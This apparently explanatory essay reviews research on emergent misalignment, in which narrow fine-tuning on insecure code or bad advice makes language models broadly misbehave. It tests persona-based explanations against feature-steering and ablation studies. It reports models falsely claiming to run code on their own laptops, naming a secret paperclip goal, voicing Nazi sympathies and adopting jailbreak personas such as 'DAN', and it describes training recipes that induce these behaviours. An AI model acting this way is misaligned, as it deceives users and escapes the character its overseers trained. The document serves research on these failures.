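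Some of the evidence comes from chat models that had not been trained on bad data. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this is poor evidence about the Assistant's actual goals. But the paperclips probably came from human writing about AI, since Claude's later training is very unlikely to have introduced them.

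Anthropic is confident that this account captures an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure that the account is complete, because later training might also give the network goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text. It is also unsure whether the account will stay accurate. Developers greatly increased the amount of later training during 2025, and a model with more of it may be less like the characters learned in pretraining. A reader of the persona selection model found this question especially important and pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining.

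The account can also explain odd behaviour as a failure of simulation. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, answered no, then apologised and said yes. People rarely do this. *The Persona Selection Model* suggests that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. Similarly, a character in a story may give the wrong boiling point for water because the author intended the mistake or didn't know better, and neither would show that the author had stopped writing the character. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a failed prediction about behaviour can always be attributed to poor simulation unless somebody has measured how well the network can simulate the character.

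### Prediction and hindsight

RogerDearnaley is much more confident in simulator theory than Anthropic is, and in two posts from March 2026 compares working on language models without it to doing biology without evolution.

On the simulator view, training on insecure code favours characters who would answer every request with working code that has a security hole in it. Such a character might be a spy, a resentful employee, a professor's assistant preparing exercises, or an internet troll who vandalises code for fun. More of the same code would never show which of them wrote it, so training should leave the model with a mixture of these characters. Away from programming, the spy keeps up a cover, the professor's assistant is helpful, and the troll is as offensive as possible. This mixture would produce roughly the observed behaviour, in which the model usually answers normally but sometimes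 says it would invite Nazis to dinner.

A mixture of characters explains the mixed guest lists better than a takeover by one erratic villain does. But the mixture is fragile on the one-author reading, because if the troll were just 1 percent more likely than the spy to write each example, 6,000 examples would leave the spy with almost no weight. RogerDearnaley partly avoids this problem by assuming that the experimenters stop training long before the shift is complete, because a longer run would badly damage the model.

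The case that the theory predicts well is weaker, because the results RogerDearnaley counts as successes were already public. These include the kind of misbehaviour, its breadth and rough frequency, its appearance in base models, and its absence when users ask for insecure code. Even the estimate that the troll deserves at most about 20 percent of the probability came a year after Betley and colleagues had reported misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on their selected questions. RogerDearnaley admits that it is easy to fool oneself this way. According to the posts, Betley's team knew janus's ideas but weren't trying to confirm them. This makes it less likely that the team chose experiments to suit the theory, but others could still have fitted the explanation to the results.

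The tests built around Hitler's biography and old bird names remain better evidence. Another good test changes the prior. Tice and colleagues, whose work "The Persona Selection Model" cites, found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a model's pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better. Hubinger and colleagues had already raised the general idea when they warned about training a model to act as an AI. The experiment didn't involve narrow malicious data, though. A combined test could pretrain several models on different numbers of stories about treacherous assistants, then fine-tune them all on the same insecure code. If the reweighting view is right, the models pretrained on more of these stories should misbehave more on subjects other than code.

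### Persona features inside GPT-4o

Most of the other evidence comes from the networks' internal states. At every token, a network's internal state is a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and interpret each one by reading the texts in which it is most active.

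For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI built a dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's internal states on pretraining text. The team ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad data, and picked the 1,000 most promising features among those whose activity had risen. They then steered with each feature in both directions, limiting the strength so that no more than a tenth of the answers became incoherent.

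Adding any one of ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest, which OpenAI named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on prompts that try to jailbreak a model by giving it a new persona. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature alone separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

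The team selected these features for causing misalignment, so it is unsurprising that they do. Their meaning in ordinary text is more informative, because the team could have found features for broken code or nonsense but instead found ones for villains and sarcasm. However, a dictionary built from pretraining text can only describe a change in terms that were useful for that text, so this method would probably have missed anything new that fine-tuning also created. *The Persona Selection Model* acknowledges this general limitation, comparing it to looking for something under a streetlight because the light is better there.

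The features also help explain a conflict between experiments. Turner and colleagues had found that worse medical advice caused much more misalignment, whereas OpenAI found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which OpenAI's grader sets aside as incoherent. Obviously wrong advice also increased the activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice increased the activation of one for understatement. Someone who held the simulator view could have guessed that cartoonish advice comes from a person who is joking. The feature measurements support that guess, although no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

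### What reinforcement learning and small doses add

OpenAI also produced the effect without showing a model any bad answers. It trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with an automatic grader that gave incorrect responses higher scores. The model became misaligned on other subjects too. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model can't simply have absorbed the attitude of an example's author. OpenAI concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

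In their written reasoning, some of these models named the character they were playing. They mentioned a "bad boy persona", or "AntiGPT" and "DAN", which are names people use when trying to jailbreak ChatGPT. This is unusually direct evidence for a change of character. The jailbreak names are also evidence that some of these characters come from text written in the chatbot era.

With reinforcement learning, versions of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary version. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, safety training made no consistent difference to misalignment. This fits Jermyn's point that rewards work poorly on text the model rarely produces, whereas a supervised dataset supplies the bad answers even if the model would rarely produce them.

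Two other results are harder to explain with simple versions of Bayesian reweighting. When only 5 percent of the training data was harmful, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared by 25 percent for bad health advice, while insecure code had only a mild effect at 75 percent. In the mixture formula, a character's share of the answers equals its weight, so a small weight should produce a small amount of misbehaviour rather than none. The test may have been too small to catch rare answers. Alternatively, misbehaviour may begin only when the persona signal passes a threshold, which a weighted sum does not have.

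The other result is that the damage reverses quickly. OpenAI took the model trained on 6,000 insecure examples and fine-tuned it on secure code, and about 120 examples brought its misalignment down to 0.1 percent. With the likelihoods in the earlier saboteur table, 6,000 insecure answers provide about 46,000 bits of evidence for the saboteur over the expert. Each secure answer provides only about a third of a bit for the expert, because saboteurs also write secure code most of the time. A reasoner who assumed a single author would therefore need well over 100,000 secure examples to favor the expert again. The many-authors reading explains the quick reversal better, because under that reading the weights follow whatever data the model is currently learning from.

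Retraining on correct health advice reduced the broad misbehaviour almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent. But the resulting model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which makes it close to the character who is malicious only when programming.

### Taking the persona away and putting it in

OpenAI identified its features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so they could describe the damage rather than cause it. Nadaf instead chose, before any harmful training, the directions that separate reckless speakers from cautious ones. Together these directions form a subspace.

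During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf then removed the part of the model's internal state that lay in the subspace every time the model processed text. The share of misaligned answers was 27.7 percent without this intervention and 0.0 percent with it. Removing an equally large random subspace left the rate at 27.5 percent. In a separate test without fine-tuning, Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model as it wrote. As the strength of the added directions increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, and at least 98 percent of the answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

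The second test is less surprising than the figure suggests, because adding directions for recklessness should make a model act recklessly. The removal test is more interesting because it suggests that bad advice can't spread to other subjects without an internal signal that already existed.

The removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. Its score for giving such advice on the trained subject fell from 0.902 to zero, so the result reveals little about why the narrow lesson spreads. Nadaf judged both the narrow lesson and the broad misbehaviour by the same kind of alignment score, so anything that made every answer look better would have improved both. It would help to ask the protected model to write a convincing villain. Training it on insecure code and checking the code it writes with a security scanner would show whether it can learn a harmful task at all.

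Removing the subspace worked less well after training than during it. In a model that had already become misaligned, removal eliminated only 36 percent of the misbehaviour. If the subspace carried the whole bad character, removal should work equally well at both stages. Perhaps training gave the model other ways to express the character, or perhaps the intervention is weaker after training.

Blocking the training procedure from changing the network's weights along the persona directions also made almost no difference. The rate was 26.6 percent with the block and 26.7 percent without it. So although the signal matters, training doesn't seem to strengthen it simply by changing the weights along those directions. Nadaf cites a stranger result from Drake and Eberstadt, who pushed a smaller model away from the persona direction throughout fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent, apparently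 because training compensated for the push. They ran each condition only once, but if fine-tuning only updated the model's estimate of who wrote its data, there would be no reason for training to compensate.

Nadaf's most direct test of inference keeps the amount of bad data fixed and spreads it over more subjects. A hundred pieces of bad medical advice might come from a quack who is otherwise decent. Bad advice about medicine, money and sport, along with insecure code, points much more strongly to someone who is generally bad. If the model infers an author, the mixture should do more damage than its parts would suggest.

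Nadaf measured how much training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on four bad subjects together raised it by about 128 nats (units of natural logarithm), slightly more than the 116 or so from training on each separately and adding up the changes to the network. A harmless mixture of four subjects also raised it by about 116. When Nadaf also accounted for the rise in the log-probability of good answers, training on the bad subjects together had a smaller effect than adding up the separate changes. In written answers, 26.9 percent were misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0 percent after the harmless one, but the bad mixture wasn't reliably worse than training on one bad subject.

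Nadaf concludes that the results favour inference about an author over the view that broad harm is a by-product of learning the narrow task, but this seems too strong. The interventions support the existence of a shared signal for reckless conduct, which any explanation of the broad effect could include. Only two comparisons test inference in particular. Presenting the insecure code as teaching material made no clear difference to written answers in this model, and varied data had a small advantage. It is also unclear whether the directions come from pretraining, which could easily be tested by repeating the extraction on the base model. Lu and colleagues did something similar for the Assistant, and found the main direction that separates it from other characters in both chat models and the corresponding base models.

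### Whether the broad lesson is simply easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and others, ICLR 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't need an author. It argues that training leads to general misbehaviour because this is a more efficient and more stable solution than misbehaving on only one subject. A solution is efficient if a small change to the network greatly improves its fit to the training data, and stable if small disturbances don't spoil that fit.

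This fills a gap in the reweighting account, in which the prior determines whether fine-tuning favours an all-round saboteur or one who is malicious only in code. Nobody has explained where a network stores its prior over characters it has never encountered. But a signal that already affects advice on every subject is easy to reuse, and in practice this works like a high prior for the all-round saboteur. Nadaf makes this connection, describing the shared subspace as one reason the broad solution is easy to reach.

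The argument from ease completes reweighting if ease depends on which characters are common in human writing, but replaces it if the broad solution is easier whatever people have written. Researchers could test this by changing the pretraining text. They could pretrain one model on many documents in which programmers who plant security holes are honest and kind about everything else, and another on documents in which such programmers are bad in every way. They would then fine-tune both models on insecure code and measure how large a change each solution needs. If the documents about kind saboteurs made the narrow solution as easy to reach as the broad one, ease would depend on human writing. If the broad solution remained easier by the same margin in both models, the characters would explain little of the difference.

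Ease of learning also applies to behaviour unrelated to character. For example, it should affect whether a model trained to answer maths questions in Spanish goes on to use Spanish everywhere. Reweighting can describe this as choosing a Spanish speaker, but the description adds nothing. Reweighting is more useful for explaining the content of misbehaviour. Even if we know that a broad solution is easy to learn, we can't predict that a model trained on old bird names should act as if it were in the nineteenth century unless we also know who used those names.

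### Damage to the characters

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests whether harmful training also damages the other characters by having models play 100 different people, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. In each role, a model rates 30 items from a morality questionnaire ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code, and 73 percent after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. Across four model families, a measure of consistency fell on average by 60 percent after training on secure code and by 75 percent after training on insecure code.

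Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, but insecure code adds to it and makes the changes in answers larger. After fine-tuning on secure code, a model that changed its answer usually moved by one point, while after insecure code it often moved by two or more. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this, since scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed. GPT-4o also got all 300 trials of a simple lookup task right, answering in the questionnaire's format.

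Suppose fine-tuning only reweights characters, without any damage, and a villain keeps the same weight w whatever role the prompt describes. The average answer in each role is then (1 − w) times the role's own average plus w times the villain's. This moves every role towards the same villain and shrinks the differences between roles to 1 − w times their original size. In the experiment, these differences grew by 70 percent on average.

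The larger differences between roles could come from the experiment's low temperature rather than a failure of reweighting. The formula assumes that the model gives each answer as often as its probabilities suggest, but at the temperature of 0.1 used in the experiment, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. A moderate weight on the villain could then switch some roles completely to the villain's answer and leave others unchanged, which would increase the differences. Rerunning the questionnaires at a temperature of 1 would remove this complication. If the differences still grew, a villain with the same weight in every role could not explain them.

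Two other observations support some form of damage. When the original models played openly toxic characters, they scored low on care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, playing no role, scored high on nearly everything, so they don't resemble those characters. The paper also examines the internal states of one model, Qwen3-235B, as it reads 1,000 descriptions of people, and calculates how many independent directions effectively carry the differences between those states. Moving all the characters the same distance towards evil would leave this number unchanged. In the final layer, it fell by 10.5 percent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the extra drop was only about half a percentage point.

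The paper presents collapse as an addition to reweighting, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The evidence does limit the claim that the other characters survive unchanged. To separate the two processes, the paper proposes training on harmful data with an extra objective that preserves the original model's questionnaire answers in each role. Researchers would then test roles and questions that the objective didn't cover. If the characters stayed distinct and the Assistant still became harmful, reweighting could happen without collapse. If the Assistant stayed good, collapse might be part of what makes it harmful, or the extra objective might have stopped the model from learning.

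### Villains in documents and villains in answers

The study by Vetter and colleagues raises a different problem, because training a model on stories about villains worked poorly as a way to make it act like one. The team had found persona features in four openly available models, much as OpenAI had in GPT-4o. Steering a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with one of these features made it give misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. If such a feature stands for a character from human writing, training on the human writing that activates it most strongly should bring out that character.

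They tested this with 1,000 documents for each of three features. They generated a suitable user prompt for each document and had a language model remove leftover web page clutter while keeping the wording and tone. The highest rate of misalignment after training on these was 4.58 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. They then had the language model write new question-and-answer pairs, using each document only as a starting point. Training on these pairs raised the highest rate to 10.42 percent, with fewer than one in ten answers incoherent. Pairs built from one Gemma model's documents also raised misalignment in the other Gemma model.

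The villainous content mattered, but some of the effect came from the question-and-answer pairs regardless of their subject. In the larger Gemma model, villainous pairs led to a rate of 10.42 percent, while pairs based on randomly chosen documents led to a rate of 3.96 percent at the same settings.

More surprisingly, for 21 of 23 features, training a model on the unedited documents that activated the feature most made it more active. Yet the team found no coherent misalignment in the models trained on unedited documents, and their answers often resembled web pages. A persona feature can therefore become more active without that persona gaining weight in the Assistant's answers, which is a reason to be cautious about the other internal evidence too.

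Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may bind an existing persona to the role of the Assistant. In the notation used here, the weights are written π(c | role), with separate values for the Assistant and for document authors. This completes the reweighting account by specifying which weights the training changes, but it also limits the account, since a model can learn a great deal about bad people without adopting their character.

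Binding also explains why the sentences about Pangolin worked without any question-and-answer format. They were about an AI assistant, and the prompt then used its name. Researchers could test this explanation by taking Vetter's villain documents and changing only the villain's identity, so that half describe a human schemer and half describe the Assistant by name. If binding is what matters, the documents about the Assistant should make the model misbehave, even though nobody in them answers a user's question, and the documents about the human should not.

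The results don't show whether the format of the pairs mattered or the fact that a language model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues' result with Stack Overflow answers hints that human-written answers can cause emergent misalignment too, but even the most upvoted answers had some effect, so bad advice can't explain the whole effect. A clean comparison would need people to write harmful answers to questions, essays with the same harmful content, and harmless versions of both. If training on the harmful answers causes broad misbehaviour and training on the essays doesn't, the role of the speaker explains the difference. If neither does and only machine-written answers have this effect, emergent misalignment depends on something in the way language models write, and the characters in human writing can't explain it by themselves.
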